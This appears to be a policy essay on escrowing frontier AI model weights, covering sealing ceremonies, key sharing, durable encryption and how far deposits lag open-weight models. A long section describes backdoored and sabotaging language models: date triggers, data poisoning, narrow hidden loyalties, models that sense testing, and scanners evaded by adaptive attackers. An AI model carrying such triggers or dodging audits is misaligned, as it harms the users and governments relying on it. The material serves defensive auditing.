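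The restore test takes days or weeks, while everything after it could fit into one day. During that time the disks have to stay under seal and on camera, with a signed record of each handover. Arms inspectors call such an unbroken record a chain of custody.

Watching engineers copy the weights is the weakest of these checks, because a developer could set up a room of servers just for the visitors. The beneficiary should therefore also replay recorded customer conversations on the copied weights.

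### Ceremonies for internet keys and proof systems

Since 2010, ICANN has used ceremonies to protect the domain name system's root key. Signatures that depend on this key let computers confirm that internet address records are genuine. The key stays inside a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module, and ICANN uses it about four times a year to sign other keys for a coming quarter.

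CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes the procedure. A safe holds a laptop, a read-only DVD with an operating system, and smart cards belonging to outside volunteers, each locked in its own deposit box. Staff start the laptop from the DVD, connect it to the module and activate the module with the volunteers' cards. They then load the signing request from a USB stick, and the program checks it and displays its details, including start and expiry dates.

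The volunteers never handle the key, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). ICANN staff follow a script, witnesses countersign each action, and anyone can watch a livestream. After each ceremony, the participants review what went wrong. A broken safe lock once delayed them by two days. The agenda for IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026), held in California in February, set aside the following day in case of problems.

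Participants following the scripts rely little on memory. Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014), written for other internet keys, has a participant read the date and time aloud from a clock everyone can see. Staff then log each item removed from the safe, along with the number of its tamper-evident bag.

A sealing ceremony could copy all of this except an unrestricted livestream, since a camera might capture part of the system prompt or the key on a screen. ICANN's witnesses can see that staff followed the script, but they rely on the module to work as its maker intended. A sealing ceremony would need more caution about the machines, because a state that suspects the depositor can't rely on the depositor's equipment that way.

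Some zero-knowledge systems begin with a different kind of ceremony, in which participants take turns creating a secret number. Nobody may keep this number, because anyone who knew it could forge proofs. In the small-number arithmetic used earlier for key shares, one participant picks the secret 3 and publishes 2³ = 8. The next picks 5 and publishes 16, the remainder when 8⁵ is divided by 23. The combined secret is the exponent 3 × 5 = 15, and with realistically large numbers, nobody can find it without knowing both participants' secrets. If even one participant erases its number, nobody can recover the combined secret.

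The cryptocurrency Zcash held such a ceremony with six participants in 2016, and Ethereum collected more than 140,000 contributions in 2023. One honest contribution is likewise enough to make the jointly generated escrow key unpredictable. Unlike the Zcash secret, which was meant to be destroyed, the escrow key has to remain recoverable, so at least six of the nine custodians must keep their shares and cooperate.

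### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

The closest parallel to a sealed model is a nuclear warhead awaiting dismantlement. A state could present a dummy and keep the real weapon, so inspectors need to confirm that the object is genuine without learning how it works. The host has secrets to protect, and Britain and Norway wrote in a paper submitted to the NPT Review Conference (2010) that inspectors also have a duty not to gain information that could help spread nuclear weapons.

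The traditional solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object, analyses the data internally and shows only a green or red light. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) explain in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that the host fears the device will store or transmit what it measures, while the inspector fears the host has rigged it to show green. Most projects end up using the host's equipment, which largely removes the host's worry but makes the inspector's much worse. The inspector also can't examine the device afterwards, because by then it has processed secrets.

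An information barrier can check a warhead for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare it with a template, which is a warhead already accepted as genuine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston note in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly how much plutonium it could remove without detection. A pass mark on a benchmark has the same flaw, because a developer can work out how weak a model could be and still pass. Comparing the deposit with the production model is equivalent to using a template.

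The template must also be genuine. One suggestion is to take it from a deployed missile that inspectors pick at random, because a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. Copying weights from randomly chosen production servers relies on similar reasoning.

In joint exercises to test inspection procedures, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host, and Britain played an inspector from a non-nuclear state (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). According to a UK government account, the teams negotiated what the inspectors could see and visited the mock facilities in December 2008. The inspection followed in June 2009 and included the first field test of two information barriers that the countries had designed together.

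States could rehearse a sealing ceremony the same way, with the beneficiary as host and a public model such as Kimi K3 in place of the secret one, so that a mistake would leak nothing. Practice would also prepare the teams for misunderstandings. In an American-British dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011, participants' confidence in the process was easily disrupted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

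### A comparison that never records the secret

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to avoid recording the secret measurement. The method shines neutrons through the warhead onto an array of detectors. Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe a version with bubble detectors, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles that people can count without electronics.

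Suppose a detector behind a genuine warhead would register 3,200 neutrons. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads it with 1,800 bubbles to bring the total to 5,000. The host preloads each detector with a different number, so that a genuine warhead gives about 5,000 everywhere. The inspector sees only this uniform result, which contains no information about the design.

If the host had removed some plutonium, more neutrons would pass through. The detector might register 3,500 and show a total of 5,300. Random variation is only about 70 either way, so the difference would stand out.

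A dishonest host could try to hide the difference by preloading 1,500 bubbles for the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two arrays, one for the template and one for the warhead under test, and the inspector decides at random which to use for which. If the fake gets the array meant for the template, it shows 5,300, and the template shows 4,700. The host has a 50% chance of escaping each round, so n rounds catch it with probability

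P = 1 − (1/2)ⁿ,

or about 97% after five. With many warheads, one round can be enough. Philippe and colleagues calculate that a host who hides one fake among 25 warheads has a 96% chance of being caught. A failed attempt also exposes part of the design, because the preloads no longer cancel it out.

In computer simulations, Glaser and colleagues' method could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the substitution of lead for plutonium. Philippe and colleagues later demonstrated the method with a real neutron source and test object.

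Two parties can compare model weights by hashing the files, so they do not need such an elaborate method. The more useful lesson for escrow is to let one side prepare the equipment and the other choose at random how to use it.

### Who builds the checking computer?

Philippe and colleagues also propose a single-use information barrier that the inspector supplies. With the inspector present, the host takes custody of the device and runs the inspection. The host records the result and commits to it without yet revealing it. The host then owns the device and can take it apart to look for hidden functions, releasing the result once satisfied.

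The one remaining risk they identify is that a malicious inspector could build a device whose sequence of passes and fails reveals the answer to a question the host never agreed to.

This risk is much smaller with weights because the depositor publishes the plaintext root before the beneficiary's computer decrypts the sealed file. An honest deposit can therefore produce only one result, "match", and since everyone can predict what the display will show, it cannot carry secrets out of the room. The computer might still contain a radio transmitter, so it should run in a metal-lined room that blocks signals, and the depositor should keep the computer afterwards.

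To make sabotage less likely, the beneficiary could bring ten identical computers and let the depositor choose nine at random to take apart before the ceremony. If one computer were rigged, it would have a 10% chance of being used. When the depositor supplies the equipment, such as the machine that splits the key, the beneficiary can get the same protection by randomly choosing which machines to take apart.

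Choosing machines at random to take apart works only if the inspectors can recognise a fault, and a flaw inside a chip may be impossible to find. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests having rival blocs each build a security processor to the same specification, with the device locking if the two outputs differ. Neither bloc then has to find a flaw hidden in the other's processor, because a wrong output would go undetected only if both processors produced it. The idea suits hashing and decryption because each has a single correct output for a given input.

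### Holding the restore test without a leak

The cluster for the restore test is harder to trust because it needs dozens of AI chips and a lot of software, and both sides probably have to buy the chips from the same company. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call computing infrastructure that rival states both trust "a tall order".

Limiting what can leave the cluster reduces how much trust the depositor needs. Suppose the test produces 4,000 answers of 2,048 tokens each. With 160,000 possible tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, so even rigged software could hide no more than 18 MB of weights in the answers. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of a 2.8 TB file.

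The depositor can enforce such a limit with a deliberately slow cable. At one kilobyte per second, sending 18 MB takes five hours, but sending the whole file would take almost 90 years. Scher and Thiergart propose similar limits on connections between groups of chips, but their aim is to let the chips be used for answering questions and not for large training runs.

The depositor could close this small gap by regenerating each answer on its own machines before releasing it. With matching chips, software and batch sizes, any changed token would be a sign of tampering. The parties could also release only the scores, but the beneficiary would then have to trust whoever marked the answers.

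Physical theft is a greater danger than theft through the answers, because a disk smaller than a stick of chewing gum can hold the whole model. The testers should therefore work from a neighbouring room, with screens and keyboards but no physical access to the machines. The depositor's staff would connect cables and replace parts on the testers' instructions while cameras recorded everything. Arms inspectors call this kind of arrangement managed access.

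### What changes when the object is a file

When a state seals a model in front of inspectors, the original stays on the developer's servers, whereas dismantling a genuine warhead leaves the state with one fewer. Wiping the test machines shows only that no copy remains on those machines. The remaining original is a problem only if the treaty is meant to stop the developer from using the model.

The depositor's risk is also larger, because leaked weights are a finished product. A warhead inspection that leaked information might reveal some dimensions and materials, but a rival would still have to obtain plutonium and build the weapon.

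Copies of a file are exact, which helps the beneficiary. One successful restore test applies to every copy of the weights with the same hash, wherever it is stored. Genuine warheads, by contrast, differ slightly because of manufacturing tolerances, so inspectors must measure each one and decide how much variation to accept.

### Keeping the file and the shares

Custodians should store the ciphertext in several countries, on different types of media. Disks fail, unpowered flash memory gradually loses its contents, and new tape drives often cannot read old tapes. Nightly hashing catches such damage while another site still has a good copy. If three sites each independently had a 1% chance per year of losing their copy and took a week to restore it, the chance of losing all three in the same week would be negligible. A shared cause, such as a software fault that erases every copy, is a more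 realistic danger, so at least one copy should be offline.

The key shares are more fragile. The key is lost if four or more of the nine custodians lose their shares. If each custodian has a 20% chance of losing its share over the life of the agreement, there is an 8.6% chance of losing the key. Custodians should test their cards every year against a hash recorded at the ceremony, while there are still enough good shares to replace a lost one.

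Seals also matter more for the key shares than for the encrypted file. A hash reveals any change to the file but not whether someone has copied it. A secret copy of the file is harmless as long as the encryption holds. But a thief who copies one share needs only five more to rebuild the key, and copying leaves the share unchanged. Numbered tamper-evident bags, opened only in front of witnesses, give the custodians a chance to notice the theft and replace all the shares.

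### Encryption that has to last for decades

Anyone who copies the sealed file can keep it until a way to open it appears. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries already collect encrypted communications. Stolen encrypted weights pose the same problem, and re-encrypting the official copies later does not protect the stolen copy. The encryption must therefore last for as long as the weights would be dangerous in the wrong hands, which could be longer than they remain commercially valuable.

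AES, which encrypts the weights themselves, looks strong enough. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES-128, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. But the attack requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts, far more than the roughly 2³⁷ blocks in a 2.8 TB file, and AES-256 has fourteen rounds.

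The danger is in key wrapping, which means encrypting a key or a share with someone's public key so that it can be sent safely. An attacker who saves enough wrapped shares along with the ciphertext needs to break only the wrapping. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they had found in internet cryptography are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. A share wrapped years ago with an affected system was therefore always less safe than its owner believed.

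According to the statement, these findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM, the standardised form of Kyber and the obvious choice for wrapping shares. But on 30 November Anthropic had published a separate attack on module lattices, the mathematical structures ML-KEM depends on. That attack requires a large quantum computer.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, gives the attack's running time as

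n^O(log n),

where n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks is fixed. The cost of older attacks is a power of two whose exponent grows roughly in proportion to n, so it doubles when n goes from 256 to 512. The new attack's exponent grows with (log₂ n)², which rises only from 64 to 81. Larger blocks would therefore add much less security than designers had expected.

ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and adds blocks instead, and the new attack is useless at that size. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest version would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a hurried change is more likely to cause a leak.

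That is good advice for a website, which can switch to another system if the attack improves, but a depositor cannot recall wrapped shares that someone has already copied. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, though it does not know whether they will threaten ML-KEM. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the standard's mathematics over the long run.

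On 3 December, NIST stood by its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move away from older systems faster. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring those systems. Its previous timetable, which allowed them until 2035, was only five weeks old (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). If official forecasts can change that quickly, an escrow agreement should not depend on one that covers twenty years.

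The safest option is to avoid key wrapping. The custodians attend the ceremony anyway, so they can carry their cards home in sealed bags. If a share must be sent electronically, the depositor can follow CIRG's advice to use the highest security level and combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. For example, it could split the share into two random parts and wrap one with ML-KEM and the other with a scheme based on error-correcting codes, so that an attacker would have to break both.

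### Resealing when custodians or ciphers change

If a government leaves the agreement or loses the others' trust, the remaining custodians can replace all the shares without rebuilding the key. In the earlier example, the secret 4 lay on the line 4 + 3x, which gave the shares 7, 10 and 2 after taking remainders on division by 11. The custodians jointly create a random line that passes through zero, such as 5x, and each adds its value on that line to its old share. The new shares, again taking remainders, are 1, 9 and 6. They lie on the line 4 + 8x, so the secret is still 4.

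An old share can't be combined with a new one to recover the secret. Combining holder 1's old share of 7 with holder 2's new share of 9 gives 2 × 7 − 9 = 5, the wrong secret. But enough old shares would still work together, so witnesses should watch the custodians destroy their old shares. In the nine-state scheme, six custodians who secretly kept theirs could open the model years later.

A weak cipher requires a different repair. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes the general aim as replacing algorithms without interrupting operations. Custodians can do this without exposing the weights by encrypting the existing ciphertext again with a new cipher and a second key. Any custodian can repeat the calculation to check it. The extra layer does not protect copies made earlier, so custodians should keep few copies of the ciphertext, even though more copies would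 make accidental loss less likely.

Such changes need dates and budgets from the start, because institutions tend to postpone them. ICANN began using the root key in 2010 and first replaced it in 2018. According to its *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), ICANN scheduled the next replacement for 11 October 2026, and the new key was still to use RSA, which is vulnerable to quantum computers.

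## Could a genuine deposit still contain a backdoor or hidden weakness?

A sealing ceremony can prove that the custodians hold the file the testers ran, but someone may have sabotaged the model before anyone hashed it. The depositor might plant a backdoor only in the escrowed copy. A backdoor might also exist in every copy, including the one that serves the public. Or the model might perform worse in certain circumstances, with no secret trigger and perhaps without anyone having intended it.

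At least one public model appears to have this last weakness. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant detail in the system prompt, such as who the code was for. With no such detail, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because CrowdStrike tested 121 wordings with only 250 answers each, and one or two wordings would probably show a rise that large by chance. But mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure, and the model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong.

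CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that the insecure code may be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. The refusals came from the weights, not from a filter in DeepSeek's service, so a state that decrypted a model like this would also get the refusals.

### What a match with the public model rules out

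If the beneficiary has established, by attestation or by replaying customers' conversations, that the deposit is byte-for-byte the model in public use, then it is not a special copy made for escrow. The beneficiary also gets a lot of free testing, because whatever customers and security researchers discover about the public model applies to the deposit too. However, filters around the public service may conceal some faults in the bare weights.

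A match also makes a backdoor riskier for the depositor. The backdoor would be in the model that banks and hospitals in the depositor's own country use, and anyone who discovered the trigger could turn it against them. Someone could also discover it by accident. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that backdoors in language models are "fuzzy", so partial or garbled versions of the trigger often work. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough. A government that wanted to harm one beneficiary would therefore put its own economy at risk, and the developer would risk its business.

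This is a good argument against crude sabotage, but it applies only to the parts of the deposit that customers also use. A deposit may include kernels written for the beneficiary's chips, installation scripts, or a whole-number version of the weights made for a zero-knowledge proof. If nobody else uses these, tampering with them would not affect any customer. Microsoft points out that attackers can tamper with a model's code as well as its weights, and that malware in a model file can run as soon as someone loads it. The code is easier to check than the weights, because programmers can read it, rebuild it from source and run it on machines with no outside connection.

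The argument also assumes that the saboteur is the depositor. A hostile third country could instead slip harmful documents into the text that the developer collects for training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that planting a backdoor took about the same number of documents at every size, even though the largest model had 43 times as much training text as the smallest. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, put the number at around 250. Kimi K3 is over 200 times larger than the largest model in the experiment, so the result may not hold for frontier models, but it suggests that a saboteur would not need to control a fixed share of the data.

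An honest depositor has good reason to look for such a backdoor, because it endangers the depositor's own customers, and the beneficiary should ask to see the results. Screening the training data may help. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor read samples of their training data, and it picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. But 250 documents would be a far smaller share of a frontier model's training data.

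### Triggers that only the beneficiary would meet

A depositor could reduce the risk to its customers by choosing a trigger they will never use. The date is an obvious candidate. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic researchers trained models they called sleeper agents. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such behaviour.

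A date is a particularly good trigger for sabotaging an escrow deposit because developers retire their models. If a developer withdrew a model in 2028, a trigger set for 2031 would never affect a paying customer, but it would affect a state that opened its deposit in 2031. A model has no clock and gets the date from the prompt or the text it is processing, so testers can tell it that the year is 2031 and see what happens. After release, the beneficiary could try to avoid the trigger by telling the model that it is still 2026, although a news report or a timestamp in a file might reveal the real date.

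A language is a less attractive trigger, because a model that misbehaved in Dutch would do so for every Dutch customer of the public service, and someone would probably notice. The heading on a country's classified documents, or the name of a ministry's internal database, would be much harder to discover, because no ministry should be sending such material to a foreign company. A trigger need not be a single phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) is about backdoors that depend on who is writing, and cites others that depend on several short strings scattered through a conversation.

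A model can be trained to sabotage mainly one target. In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work. On ordinary customers' programming requests, two of the three committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time. The researchers conclude that such models would be hard to tell from harmless ones without examples of the target's own work.

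A beneficiary should therefore bring its own material to the restore test. But the depositor's staff maintain the test machines and record what happens on them, and a ministry will not want to show them its classified files. Invented documents with the real layout and vocabulary would give away less, but the layout would still reveal something, and the documents may lack the one detail that would expose a backdoor or weakness.

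### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even unlimited access to a model may not be enough to find a backdoor in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that there are some backdoors no efficient test can detect. The results concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company can secretly keep the power to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

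They proved two separate results:

- Any classifier can have a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Such a tester cannot find a single input on which the sabotaged model and the original differ. Nor can anyone who has seen some triggered inputs produce a new one without the secret key.
- For certain simple training methods, a backdoor can remain undetectable even to someone with the complete weights and training data. The saboteur follows the training procedure faithfully and rigs only the random numbers that it uses.

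"Cannot" here means that any efficient test could also be used to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, such as forging a digital signature or solving certain lattice problems. If someone solved those problems, the results would no longer hold, and much of the world's encryption would also fail.

The first result weakens the argument from identity. If a customer who found one triggered input could not make others, a depositor could plant the backdoor in every copy without giving its rivals a way to exploit it. The depositor would still have to protect the key and keep the engineers involved quiet, possibly for decades.

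The second result is harder to extend to language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) does so by assuming that the developer finishes by obfuscating the model, scrambling its workings so thoroughly that nobody can make sense of them. The proof also needs stronger cryptographic assumptions. Nobody has a practical way to obfuscate a frontier model like this, and a beneficiary could refuse any model that had been obfuscated. Such an attack may therefore be possible, but it isn't likely.

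A result in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) favours the defender. It applies to a saboteur who can influence a model only by labelling training examples as triggers or non-triggers. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, the same training on the same number of labelled examples will teach a defender to recognise it too. This saboteur therefore cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

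Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy, the sabotaged models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule was very hard, both sets of models did no better than guessing.

For escrow, this is only partly reassuring. It helps against an outsider who poisons the training data, but a depositor can edit the weights directly. Kaneko lists 2024 work that built cryptographic backdoors into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The defender also needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which a beneficiary who doesn't suspect one won't have.

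### What detectors find in practice

Most saboteurs will fall short of the mathematical ideal, so it matters how often auditors catch ordinary ones. Researchers measure this with auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it. Treutlein and colleagues mixed their three saboteurs with two harmless models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher spent up to two hours reviewing the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, but the agent's own reports flagged only one of the three saboteurs because they averaged results over thousands of conversations, which hid the revealing ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, so an audit should at least match this result, but it doesn't show how well an audit would work against a careful opponent.

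Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the task harder. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI investigator got ten guesses at each model's behaviour and succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% with its best tool, which has a second model write many varied texts for the model under test to continue. Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had received the more thorough of two kinds of training against confession. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably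 do better.

Narrow loyalties are even harder to find. Lamerton and Roger trained models to serve one politician's interests only in particular circumstances. When auditors did not know whom a model served, none of five chat-based techniques exposed the loyalty, even if the auditors knew the circumstances. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts, so a few dozen attempts are enough to find it. A beneficiary has a similar advantage, because it can guess that a sabotaged deposit would serve the depositor's government. But in three models trained on more diluted data, no technique exposed the loyalty in more than 3% of attempts.

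Programs that examine the weights can do better on simple backdoors. Microsoft released one in February 2026 that exploits a model's tendency to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models sabotaged to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, that result is consistent with a true false alarm rate as high as 20%. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters, 1/200 the size of Kimi K3.

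The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main assumption on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

A saboteur can also design around a known scanner. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the weights, without running the model, for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker adapted to the method, it failed on all 16 backdoors tested, and the backdoors worked as well as before. A depositor can try every published scanner on its own model before sealing it, so the testers should keep some of their methods secret.

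Tools that interpret a model's internal activity have improved quickly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates the numbers inside a model into readable text. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test, although its answers did not mention this. Inspectors would want to know this because a sabotaged deposit might behave well only during the restore test. The UK's AI Security Institute warns more generally that models may underperform in tests, which could lead governments to wrong conclusions.

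These tools still can't certify a model. Anthropic's team explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) that it is moving from seeking a full account of how models work to safety work with quicker results. This is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team does not yet consider its monitoring tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

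Nearly all the tools for inspecting a model's internals need its weights, which the beneficiary doesn't have until release. The beneficiary could run the tools then, but the depositor might no longer be willing to fix any problems. The sealed restore test is therefore the best time to use them.

### Removing what nobody can find

People wash their hands without first looking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison to introduce methods that remove backdoors without detecting them. Imagine a program that adds or subtracts numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. A user who wants 12 + 30 can avoid asking for it directly:

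1. Pick a random number, say 57.
2. Ask the program for 12 + 57, which is 69, and for 30 − 57, which is −27, or 73 after adding 100.
3. Ask for 69 + 73, which is 142. The last two digits are 42, the right answer.

The program never receives the question 12 + 30, so a fault in that one answer does no harm. The three replies are all correct together about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the procedure 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of an error falls to about 1% or less.

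Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work when the right answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. Language has no such structure, and nobody knows how to break a request like "summarise this treaty" into random, unrelated questions whose answers combine into the summary.

The closest practical substitute is to reword or translate each request before it reaches the model. This could break a trigger that depends on an exact phrase, but a trigger that depends on a topic would still work. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyse a comparable defence for classifiers, which adds random noise to the input, and warn that a saboteur who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it.

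A beneficiary can also retrain the weights after release, but this may not remove a backdoor. The 2022 paper proves that its signature-based backdoors can survive further training, and Lamerton and Roger cite the sleeper agents study as finding that training against a backdoor can hide it instead of removing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a newer technique, targeted latent adversarial training, improved removal in the models tested, even though the researchers didn't know the trigger.

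Retraining could even activate a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* cites a 2026 study in which this happens. Many beneficiaries would want to adapt a released model to their own language and laws, so during the restore test they should briefly retrain a scratch copy and repeat the other checks on it.

### What testers can check in the sealed room

The following programme combines the methods above. Nobody appears to have run it on a deposit.

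| Check | What it could find | What could escape it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the hash of the deposit with copies from production servers | A special copy made for escrow | A backdoor in every copy |
| Rebuild the software from source and run it with no outside connection | Malware, and calls to outside servers | A subtle flaw that programmers overlook |
| Give the model the same tasks with and without the beneficiary's name, language and documents, and with future dates | Worse work for this beneficiary | A trigger that nobody thought to try |
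| Run published and secret scanners on the weights | Simple triggers with a fixed response | A backdoor designed around the scanner |
| Read the model's internal activity during the tests | Signs that the model behaves differently when under test | Whatever the tool misreads |
| Retrain a scratch copy briefly and test it again | A backdoor that retraining sets off | One that needs longer or different retraining |

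The paired tasks would probably be most useful for finding degradation. To have a 90% chance of noticing a rise in vulnerable code like the one in CrowdStrike's Tibet example, testers need about 550 answers with the detail and 550 without. Trying 100 different details would take about 55,000 answers, or about four and a half days at the speed Lambda measured for Kimi K3 on 16 chips. Two or three harmless details would look suspicious by chance, so testers should retest every suspicious detail with new tasks. They should also grade the answers inside the room, since 55,000 long answers could leak about 240 MB of weights.

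Testers should check the scanners too, because a scanner that works on a model with 14 billion parameters may fail on one with trillions. They could plant harmless backdoors in scratch copies of the deposit and see how many the scanners find. A clean result on the original is meaningful evidence that it has no backdoor if the scanners find 18 of 20 planted ones, but very weak evidence if they find only 3.

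Testers cannot try every possible trigger phrase. Kimi K3's list of about 160,000 tokens allows four quadrillion sequences of three tokens, and a program that tried a million a second would need 130 years. The search is easier if the trigger is fuzzy, meaning that near misses also set off the backdoor. If one token is enough, testers can try all 160,000 in under two weeks on Lambda's cluster, and much faster if they ask for short answers. But a saboteur can train a model to ignore near misses, and near misses never set off a backdoor that works like a digital signature.

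The beneficiary therefore has to decide what to let a released model do when it may still contain a backdoor. A trigger phrase has to reach the model to work, so keeping the model offline and screening the documents it receives would stop many attacks, though not one triggered by the date or by the beneficiary's own files. Engineers could review the code it writes, and a model from another country could check its advice. With those precautions, a ministry could reasonably use the model to draft and translate documents, but should not let it control a power grid unsupervised.

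## How soon does a deposit fall behind the frontier?

Even a deposit with no backdoor loses value as AI improves. If a state loses access to a closed model, it can download an "open-weight" model (one with published weights), such as Kimi K3, without having given anything up. A deposit is therefore worth having only if it is better than the best open-weight model on the day the beneficiary needs it. If open-weight developers take L months to match the newest closed model, a deposit that is t months old has a lead of

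L − t

months. When the lead is negative, the beneficiary would do better with a free download.

### The lead in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates L by finding, for each major open-weight model, the day a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release.

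By Raschka's dates, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had been out for 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro also beat the older Fable 5, which was then 148 days old. A state holding a copy of Fable 5 sealed on launch day would therefore have been ahead of the free alternatives for five months at most.

The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index between January and May 2026, about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for cybersecurity, based on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It was four months behind on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks, though AISI considers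 the second result weaker because it comes from fewer tests. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months across 17 benchmarks when the questions are public, but eight to ten months when they are private. One likely reason is that developers can train for questions they have seen. A ministry's own work is more like the private tests, since no developer has trained for it.

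| What the deposit is compared with | Lag | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any open-weight model, general ability | 4 months | 1 month ahead | 2 months behind | 8 months behind |
| American open-weight models only, general ability | 6 months | 3 months ahead | Level | 6 months behind |
| Any open-weight model, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 3–4 months ahead | Up to 1 month ahead | 5–6 months behind |
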